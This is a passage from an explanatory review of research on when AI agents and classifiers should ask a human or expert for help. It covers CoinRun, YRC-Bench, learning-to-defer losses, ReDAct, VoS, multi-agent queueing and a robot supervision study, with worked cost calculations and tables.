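A simple calculation suggests why random asking did well. Suppose a level takes 100 steps and help is useful only during the ten steps around the coin. An agent that uses all ten of its requests at the wall gets no useful help. An agent that asks on a random 10% of steps has a 65% chance of asking at least once near the coin (1 − 0.9¹⁰), though one well-timed action may not be enough to collect it. Trinh and colleagues likewise suspect that random asking worked because it brought help earlier in the level.

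Random asking is therefore a useful baseline for any trigger in a task with many steps. If a trigger does no better than random asking at the same rate, the test gives no evidence that its score can identify the right moments to ask. Comparing a trigger only with an agent that never asks, as in the first CoinRun result, shows only that getting help improves performance.

To find out how much better a trigger could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two policies to decide at each step which agent should act. They trained both on the test levels with the expert available, an advantage a real agent would not have. Both policies did far better than all the other triggers, and better than the expert playing alone.

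The two policies differed only in their input. The one that received the raw image asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The one that received the first agent's internal features asked on 6.1% of steps when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it was not. It tended to ask near ledges, where the agent had to decide whether and how far to jump. In many levels the coin was on a ledge, so this was a good strategy for a policy that could not tell where the coin was.

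Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin. During training, running to the right always led to the reward, so the agent could get the reward without recognising the coin. If this is correct, no trigger that relies only on those features can detect that the coin has moved, however well it measures novelty or confidence. The classifier whose features for dogs overlapped with those for cats had a similar problem.

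The evidence for this diagnosis is indirect. The features might contain some trace of the coin that the second policy did not learn to use because ledges worked well enough. Training a probe to locate the coin from the features would be a more direct test. The diagnosis also does not explain why Deep SVDD failed on raw images, which do show the coin. Deep SVDD had no information indicating that a few yellow pixels mattered more than a new background. The theorems about asking for help in unfamiliar states avoid both problems by assuming a distance that already reflects which differences matter.

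### Nineteen environments

CoinRun is a single game, chosen because agents are known to learn the wrong goal in it. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports a much broader comparison using YRC-Bench (for "yield and request control"), a benchmark of 19 environments: three grid mazes, 11 video games and five simulated robot-arm tasks. In each one, an agent trains on easier or more familiar versions of a task, then faces harder or different ones with an expert available.

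Danesh and colleagues penalize each step on which the expert acts by α times the expert's average reward per step. They vary α from 0 to 1 and score each trigger by the area under its curve of average return against α. When α is 1, leaving every step to the expert earns about zero.

An engineer has to choose the trigger's threshold before seeing the test tasks or the expert. Danesh and colleagues simulate this by training a deliberately weak copy of the agent and letting the original agent act as its expert on the training tasks. They choose the threshold that works best for this pair. They leave out environments where they could not get the weak copy to perform similarly enough to the agent on the test tasks, so the results may make this way of choosing thresholds look somewhat better than it is.

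None of the 23 methods was best in more than three environments. Asking at random, with a probability chosen in the simulation, was again a strong baseline and beat more sophisticated triggers in several environments. Triggers based on the agent's output did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments. Danesh and colleagues suggest that simple confidence scores are often enough, but they used a software library's default settings for Deep SVDD. The result is therefore a reason to try output scores first, but weaker evidence against novelty detection in general.

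In three environments, simple triggers came close to the best policy that Danesh and colleagues could train on the test tasks. One was a maze with a gap in a wall of lava, where a wrong step is fatal. The researchers explain that the agent was confident in most of the maze but uncertain near the lava, where help was most valuable. In CoinRun, the agent's confidence dropped only after it had made a mistake.

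To locate the weakness of the other triggers, Danesh and colleagues replaced one part of the process at a time with an oracle, which had access to the test tasks and the expert:

- An oracle for choosing thresholds tested each candidate under the real conditions. It made little difference in most environments, with CoinRun and one other game as the main exceptions.
- An oracle for generating triggers trained neural networks on the test tasks to decide when to ask. It brought large gains in 10 of the 19 environments.

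Better thresholds would therefore help little in most environments. On the robot arm tasks, even the worst of the trained networks beat the best ordinary trigger. In box packing, for example, it scored 0.83 against 0.73, and the gaps on the other four tasks were larger.

Danesh and colleagues conclude that a threshold on a single score is too simple a rule, and that researchers should look for more flexible ones. The experiment does not fully support this. The trained networks could represent more complicated rules than the ordinary triggers, but they had also practised on the test tasks with the expert who would help them. An agent without that practice might gain much less from a more flexible rule. The large gains show the value of asking for help at the right time, but they do not show how well an agent could time its requests before practising on the test tasks.

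In 15 of the 19 environments, the trained networks did better when their input included the raw observation than when it contained only the agent's features or output probabilities. The difference was small in the grid mazes, where the observations are simple, and larger in the video games and robot tasks. This extends the lesson of CoinRun, since an agent trained only to do a task may discard information it would need to decide when to ask for help.

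In YRC-Bench, the experts for the mazes and video games were neural networks trained on the test tasks, and the experts for the robot arm were hand-written programs. Both kinds of expert answered immediately, and every request carried the same penalty. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that human experts are more variable and have biases, and that the real burden of a request depends on when it comes.

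This matters particularly for random asking. In a game of 350 steps, an agent that asks on a random 10% of them makes about 35 requests, most of them for a single action. A program can answer these easily, but a person would have to work out what was happening each time. ThriftyDAgger's participants handled about eight requests in the same number of steps and kept control for an average of 23 actions each time. No one has tested whether random asking would remain competitive if each interruption carried its own penalty.

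## When handing over improves the outcome

Most of the experts in these tests of robots and game-playing agents were programs that answered immediately. A human expert may know no more than the agent, answer too late to prevent harm, or be busy with another question. So even a perfect prediction that the agent will fail does not by itself justify a handoff. In Shaikh's test on programming tasks, the larger model also failed on many of the tasks that the small one got wrong.

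### Comparing the agent with the expert

The cost rule's threshold of 1 − L/E, where E is the cost of an error and L the cost of the expert's labour, assumes a human who is always right. If the expert is right about an input with probability q, deferring costs (1 − q) × E + L on average. Acting still costs (1 − p) × E, where p is the agent's own chance of being right, so the agent should defer when

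p < q − L/E.

This is Shaikh's threshold for escalating, except that it leaves out the cost of writing further tokens. Because q varies between inputs, no single confidence level separates the inputs to keep from those to hand over.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) illustrates this with a model for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer. The model is bad at recognising melanomas that lack pigment, but the doctor is even worse, so the model should keep those cases even though its confidence is low. The table uses invented numbers for this example, with a penalty of 10 for an error and 1 for a deferral.

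| Case | Model right | Doctor right | Cost of acting | Cost of deferring | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pigmented mole | 95% | 98% | 0.5 | 1.2 | act |
| Irregular pigmented mole | 80% | 97% | 2.0 | 1.3 | defer |
| Mole without pigment | 60% | 55% | 4.0 | 5.5 | act |

A trigger based only on the model's confidence would hand over the mole without pigment before any other case, which would be a mistake even if the doctor's time were free. Since neither the model nor the doctor is reliable here, a clinic might do better to order a biopsy. A biopsy that is right 99% of the time and costs 3 would lower the expected cost to 3.1.

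### How the comparison is learned

Madras and colleagues call their method learning to defer. For each training example, it needs both the right answer and the expert's decision. A network produces a prediction and a probability π of deferring, and training minimises the sum over all examples of

(1 − π) × (the model's loss) + π × (the expert's loss + γ)

where a loss is a penalty for a poor prediction and γ is a charge for asking. Raising π reduces this sum whenever the model's loss is greater than the expert's loss plus γ, so training raises π on inputs that the expert handles better. The trained agent defers when π exceeds 0.5. If the expert's loss were the same on every example, the method would reduce to ordinary rejection with a fixed charge.

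Madras and colleagues had trouble obtaining records of real decisions, so they simulated the expert with a second network that received extra information. One test involved predicting whether criminal defendants would reoffend. To make the expert inconsistent, they reversed its decisions on younger defendants with 30% probability, which left it less accurate overall than the model. An agent trained to take the expert into account deferred more often on older defendants. At every rate of deferral, it was more accurate than an agent trained without regard to the expert, and the best combinations were more accurate than either the model or the expert alone.

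Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, need only one extra output on an ordinary classifier. The network has a raw score for each class and one for "defer", and softmax turns them all into shares that add up to one. The loss for an example is

−log(share of the correct class) − m × log(share of "defer")

where m is 1 if the expert got the example right and 0 otherwise. Suppose the same input occurs many times, class k is correct with probability ηₖ, and the expert is right with probability q. The average loss is then lowest when each class has a share of ηₖ/(1 + q) and "defer" has a share of q/(1 + q). "Defer" therefore has the largest share exactly when the expert is more likely to be right than the most probable class. For the mole without pigment, the shares are 0.39 for the model's answer and 0.35 for "defer", so the model answers.

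This version includes no penalty for asking, although Mozannar and Sontag say one is easy to add. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) sets the penalty for deferring at α if the expert is wrong and zero otherwise, plus a fixed β in both cases. Here α corresponds to E and β to L.

An engineer could instead train the classifier first, then train a separate model to predict when the expert is right, and compare that prediction with the classifier's confidence. With unlimited data and flexible enough models, this leads to the same decisions as training both together. With little data, joint training can do much better, partly because it needs only one network. In one of Mozannar and Sontag's tests, a simulated expert knew five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes perfectly and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training images, joint training gave a combined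 accuracy of 70.1%, compared with 62.3% for separate training.

Another test used a more realistic simulated expert. For each CIFAR-10 test photograph, the expert picked at random one of the 50 labels that online workers had given it, and was right 95.2% of the time.

| Training | Combined accuracy | Handled by the classifier | Classifier's accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 96.3% | 52% | 99.2% |
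| Separate | 95.1% | 79% | 96.1% |

The separately trained system was no more accurate than the expert alone. The jointly trained system achieved higher accuracy by asking the expert far more often, because requests carried no penalty. In 10,000 photographs, it would make about 2,780 more requests and 120 fewer errors than the separately trained system, which is worthwhile only if an error is more than 23 times as bad as a request.

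Handing some decisions to a fair expert can make a system less fair than the classifier alone. In a test on offensive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often harmless tweets in African-American English were flagged than other harmless tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier and 0.03 for a simulated expert that was equally accurate on both groups. It was 0.449 for a system that chose between them using separately trained estimates.

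### When neither party has a track record

A company that already defers hard cases lacks much of the data that learning to defer requires. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) discusses online fraud, where analysts might review only the most difficult 5% of purchases, leaving the company with no human decisions on the other 95%. A model of the analysts' accuracy fitted to the reviewed cases may be wrong about the rest, because the two kinds of case differ.

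They also object to letting the classifier specialise in the cases it keeps, because it then can't give analysts useful advice on the cases it hands over or stand in for them when they are away. Another problem is that the method picks the best decision-maker for each case separately, so an analyst who is better than everyone else at everything gets every case. These are arguments rather than experimental results, but they apply to any organisation with a fixed number of reviewers.

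On unfamiliar inputs, p and q are both guesses. The "defer" output is learned from the training data, just as the class outputs are, so it may not be high when a classifier of cats and dogs is shown a frog. The rule still makes clear what an engineer has to assume. If the input belongs to a new class, the model cannot be right, so p is zero and deferring is better whenever q exceeds L/E. If an error is ten times as bad as a deferral, the human only needs to be right more than 10% of the time. Under covariate shift, the model may still be right, and the shift may confuse the human too. A radiologist who has never seen images from a new scanner may lose as much accuracy as the model does.

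*Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* (Pearson, 2024) proposes two ways to account for novelty in learning to defer. One lowers the classifier's confidence where training data are sparse. The other sends all unfamiliar inputs to a human and applies learning to defer only to the rest. Pearson tested both on bank-account fraud data and reports that they did better than existing methods, particularly when the data had changed. But the experts were synthetic, so the tests cannot show whether real analysts judge new kinds of fraud better than a model does, as the second method assumes.

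### Handing over one step at a time

In a task with many steps, p becomes the probability of success if the agent continues, and q becomes the probability of success if the expert steps in now. Both can change at every step. If an early mistake is hard to undo, q may already be low by the time p has fallen far enough to trigger a request.

Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAct*, tested an agent that can hand single steps to a larger language model. At each step, a small model writes out its reasoning and then names an action. The program scores the model's uncertainty from the probabilities p₁ to pₙ of the n tokens that name the action, in one of three ways:

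- sequence score: −(log p₁ + … + log pₙ)
- perplexity score: the sequence score divided by n
- mean token entropy: the average entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token

If the score exceeds a threshold, the larger model reasons about the step from scratch and chooses the action. To set the threshold, Piatrashyn and colleagues ran the small model alone on 100 tasks and picked the value that would have led to about five requests per task.

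The table shows results for 400 household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulator that describes everything in text. The small model was Qwen3-80B and the expert was GPT-5.2.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 at every step | 78.3% | $45.21 |
| Qwen3-80B, asking at random steps | 77.0% | $14.15 |
| Qwen3-80B, asking when perplexity is high | 80.8% | $16.25 |

With the perplexity score, the agent matched GPT-5.2 while using it for about 15% of steps. But asking at random did nearly as well, and the gap of 3.8 percentage points is small given the reported standard deviations of 1.1 and 2.6. In MiniGrid, where the agent must fetch a key and unlock a door, the small model completed 85.5% of tasks alone, 93.0% with random requests and 95.0% with the perplexity score. The agent also made fewer requests with the perplexity score than at random (697 against 892). As in CoinRun,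 much of the benefit came from getting help, regardless of how the agent chose when to ask.

The timing of the requests may explain why the scores did not do better, since most requests on ALFWorld came late in a task. Piatrashyn and colleagues explain that the small model becomes more uncertain as a failing attempt gets worse. The threshold also produced about 3.6 requests per task instead of five, because each step the larger model takes changes the later situations and therefore their scores. An operator using this method to plan a person's workload could misjudge it by a similar margin.

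### A warning that leaves time to recover

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that an agent needs a confidence estimate while it is still working, because a score for the final step comes too late. The decision to step in should depend on how much an intervention at that moment would change the outcome, which they call the intervention advantage. A high probability of failure is not enough on its own. In the notation of the cost rule, the intervention advantage is q − p, and the agent should ask when it exceeds L/E.

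Suppose one task has a 20% chance of success without help and 25% with it, while another has a 70% chance without help and 95% with it. A failure predictor would trigger a request for help with the first. If a failure is ten times as bad as a request, only asking for help with the second task is worthwhile.

Lin and colleagues also show that accurate confidence in each step does not guarantee accurate confidence in the whole task. Suppose each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right. All ten are right in about 60% of attempts if errors occur independently, but in 95% if the steps are always either all right or all wrong. In records from four models, with up to 50 steps per task, they found that errors at different steps were related.

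They therefore propose checking calibration separately at several points during a task. An agent that always states 80% confidence might succeed in 90% of the cases where it says this early and in 70% of those where it says it late. Pooling these cases can make the agent look perfectly calibrated, even though it is overconfident when little time is left. Their experiments found this late overconfidence. The agents' stated confidence also did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Checking calibration this way measures whether a warning is accurate at a given time, but not whether the task can still be saved.

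### Measuring the effect of help at every step

To measure directly whether help improves the outcome, one has to repeat the same attempt with and without it. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Uncertainty to Action* for 1,864 attempts by two agents, based on Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B. The tasks came from ALFWorld, an online shop called WebShop, and AppWorld, where the agent writes code to operate simulated apps. At every step except the last, they separately tried four kinds of help, none of it from a person, and let the agent finish each time, which produced about 82,000 alternative endings. The agent either reflected on its goal, received a critic's feedback, received advice based on past failures, or carried out an action chosen by a stronger model.

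They also computed 14 uncertainty scores at each step. On AppWorld, a classifier that used all 14 scores from a whole attempt separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen. But the scores that were best at detecting failed attempts were not the best at finding the steps where help would work. The correlation between the scores' rankings on these two tasks was −0.12 for Gemma and −0.41 for Qwen.

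P(True), the probability a model gives to its own answer being true, most clearly shows the difference between detecting failures and predicting where help works. It was worse than chance at detecting Qwen's failures, with an AUROC of 0.44, but it was the score most consistently related to where help worked. That relation was still weak, with a rank correlation of only 0.15 between P(True) and the benefit of advice within a typical failed attempt.

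Help could also make the outcome worse. When Li and colleagues intervened at a random step of an AppWorld attempt that would have succeeded, the average score fell by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen, on a scale from 0 to 1. Intervening once in every attempt lowered Qwen's success rate on AppWorld by 9.9 percentage points. A needless request can therefore spoil the task as well as waste the expert's time.

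Their own trigger, VoS (value of steering), is trained on the alternative endings to predict at each step how much the final score would change if advice were given. It intervenes when the prediction exceeds a threshold. They set this threshold to limit interventions in successful attempts to a chosen share between 5% and 30%. The table compares VoS with ReDAct's trigger when both had to operate during the attempt. The figures are percentages on each benchmark's own measure.

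| Task and agent | No help | ReDAct's trigger | VoS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Gemma | 69.0 | 69.4 | 73.6 |
| AppWorld, Qwen | 65.5 | 64.3 | 66.6 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 74.5 | 76.1 | 82.6 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 52.5 | 69.4 | 71.1 |
| WebShop, Gemma | 66.7 | 68.6 | 72.6 |
| WebShop, Qwen | 62.5 | 64.2 | 65.6 |

Li and colleagues allowed only one intervention per attempt, whereas ReDAct normally makes several, so this is not a full test of ReDAct. For Qwen on ALFWorld, intervening in every attempt gave 69.0%, so the choice of trigger mattered little there. Some of the improvement is luck, since running an agent again from the same step can turn a failure into a success. After a correction for this, VoS was still the best trigger in ten of 12 settings. Decisions were made during the attempt in six of the 12 settings and afterwards in the other six.

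Training on the measured effect of help made the most difference when the trigger could look back over a finished attempt and choose a step to return to. In that setting, on AppWorld with Gemma, VoS reached 73.4% when trained on the effect of help and 69.3% when trained to predict failure. When it had to decide during the attempt, the figures were 73.6% and 72.5%. In attempts that help could rescue, the first step that a judge marked as wrong usually came in the last third, but help was most useful in the middle. A trigger that waits for a visible mistake will therefore often miss the best time to ask for help.

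The method needs a new set of alternative endings for each agent, kind of task and kind of help. Producing them is expensive when models give the help and impossible when people do, because people cannot answer tens of thousands of trial requests. An engineer who wants to predict the value of human help has to learn from far fewer interventions.

### Several agents and one person

The downside of a request also depends on whether other agents are waiting. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that work for the same person. Each agent lacks one piece of information, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase. It can submit its question at any time. In each period it can also search old records, do work that does not depend on the answer, or wait. The person is free in each period with probability a and answers at most one question per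 period.

An agent that has asked and has no other work left should keep searching while the person is busy, as long as

s × (h + w/a) > c

where s is the probability that the next search succeeds, h the cost of the person's answer, w the cost of one period's delay and c the cost of a search. If h and w are 1, c is 0.1 and the person is free half the time, searching is worthwhile when its chance of success is above 3.3%. If the person is free only a tenth of the time, a chance of 0.9% is enough.

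An agent with other work to do may be right to ask sooner, because it can continue that work while it waits, whereas searching would take time away from it. In one example, adding one period of other work raises the probability that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. Making few requests therefore doesn't prove that an agent uses people's time well.

Wang and colleagues also prove that no score based on one agent's situation alone can always identify which agent's question the person should answer first. Suppose task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer in the records. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has a 10% chance. If these are the only tasks, the person should answer A first. Now add task C, which is less urgent still and which only the person can resolve. The person should then answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer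 and leave the person free for C. Novelty scores and competence estimates are both based on one agent's situation, so neither is always enough to order the queue correctly.

Wang and colleagues define the price of sharing a person as the extra cost two tasks incur because each lacks its own human. If neither agent has other work or can find its answer on its own, the price is the smaller of the two delay costs divided by a. With delay costs of 4 and 1 per period and a person who is free half the time, it is 2. Their agents never act on a guess, but adding such a price to L in the cost rule shows how a queue should change the threshold for asking. If an error costs 10 and a perfect human's answer costs 1, the threshold falls from 90% to 70% when the request also delays others at a cost of 2. Waymo's taxis faced this situation during the San Francisco power failure, when many cars requested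 confirmation at once.

Wang and colleagues' method adds up the costs for all pairs of tasks and chooses the plan with the lowest estimated total. In 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the best possible. Always asking the human cost 31% more than the best possible, and searching once before asking cost 43% more. A policy that planned for each agent as if it had its own human was 1.2% worse on average, but up to 21% worse in single cases. The method's advantage over that policy grew with the number of agents, from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48.

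In a further test, real language-model agents did purchasing tasks, with a script in place of the person. When the person was free a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, the method saved an average of 11.2% compared with planning for each agent separately, but with a standard deviation of 27.2% across only ten sets of tasks. When the person was always free and searches were expensive, the two policies made the same decisions. The person's answers were always right in both the model and the test, so these results concern the person's availability, not their competence.

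### Predicting whether a person will help

Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, tested with real people a trigger that compares asking for help with continuing alone. Their robot explores an area by itself, and a human supervisor can redirect it when it gets stuck. A network takes the robot's recent movements and a map of its surroundings as input. It estimates the long-term value of asking and of not asking, and these estimates determine whether the robot asks. The network also predicts how much progress the robot will make alone (its autonomy) and how helpful an intervention would be. These predictions do not directly trigger a request, but learning to make them shapes the features that the decision relies on.

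Jiang and colleagues trained the network on 134 simulated missions, labelling an intervention as helpful if the explored area grew substantially afterwards. Because the robot might have made the same progress without help, they also replayed 40 situations with and without an intervention. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with the intervention.

They first compared triggers using simulated supervisors modelled on 27 people. Under the fixed rule, the robot asked for help when it had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. The table shows the area explored, in square metres.

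| Trigger | Expert supervisors | Novice supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 199.0 | 189.7 |
| Learned, no extra predictions | 220.2 | 198.6 |
| Learned, predicting autonomy | 224.5 | 215.9 |
| Learned, predicting helpfulness | 226.7 | 203.8 |
| Learned, predicting both | 232.0 | 217.0 |

With novices, predicting helpfulness barely increased the total area when the network also predicted autonomy, but it raised progress in the ten seconds after a request, from 8.1 to 12.0 square metres.

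Twenty people then supervised a four-legged Spot robot outdoors while checking the objects it had detected. Each completed three ten-minute sessions, one without requests from the robot, one with the fixed rule and one with the learned trigger.

| Measure | No requests | Fixed rule | Learned trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Requests per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
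| Requests followed by an intervention and progress | none | 47% | 63% |
| Workload reported by participants (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

With the learned trigger, the robot explored more while making fewer requests, and participants found the work easier. Well-timed requests let people attend to something else, as they did for ThriftyDAgger's participants, who played a card game between requests. Participants' trust in the robot and their ratings of how useful its requests were did not differ significantly between the two triggers.

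Jiang and colleagues found that the trigger sent requests for help mostly when predicted autonomy was low, and within those situations more often when predicted helpfulness was high. Comparing p and q leads to the same pattern. But the study with real people did not include a version that predicted only autonomy, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from predicting whether the person would help.
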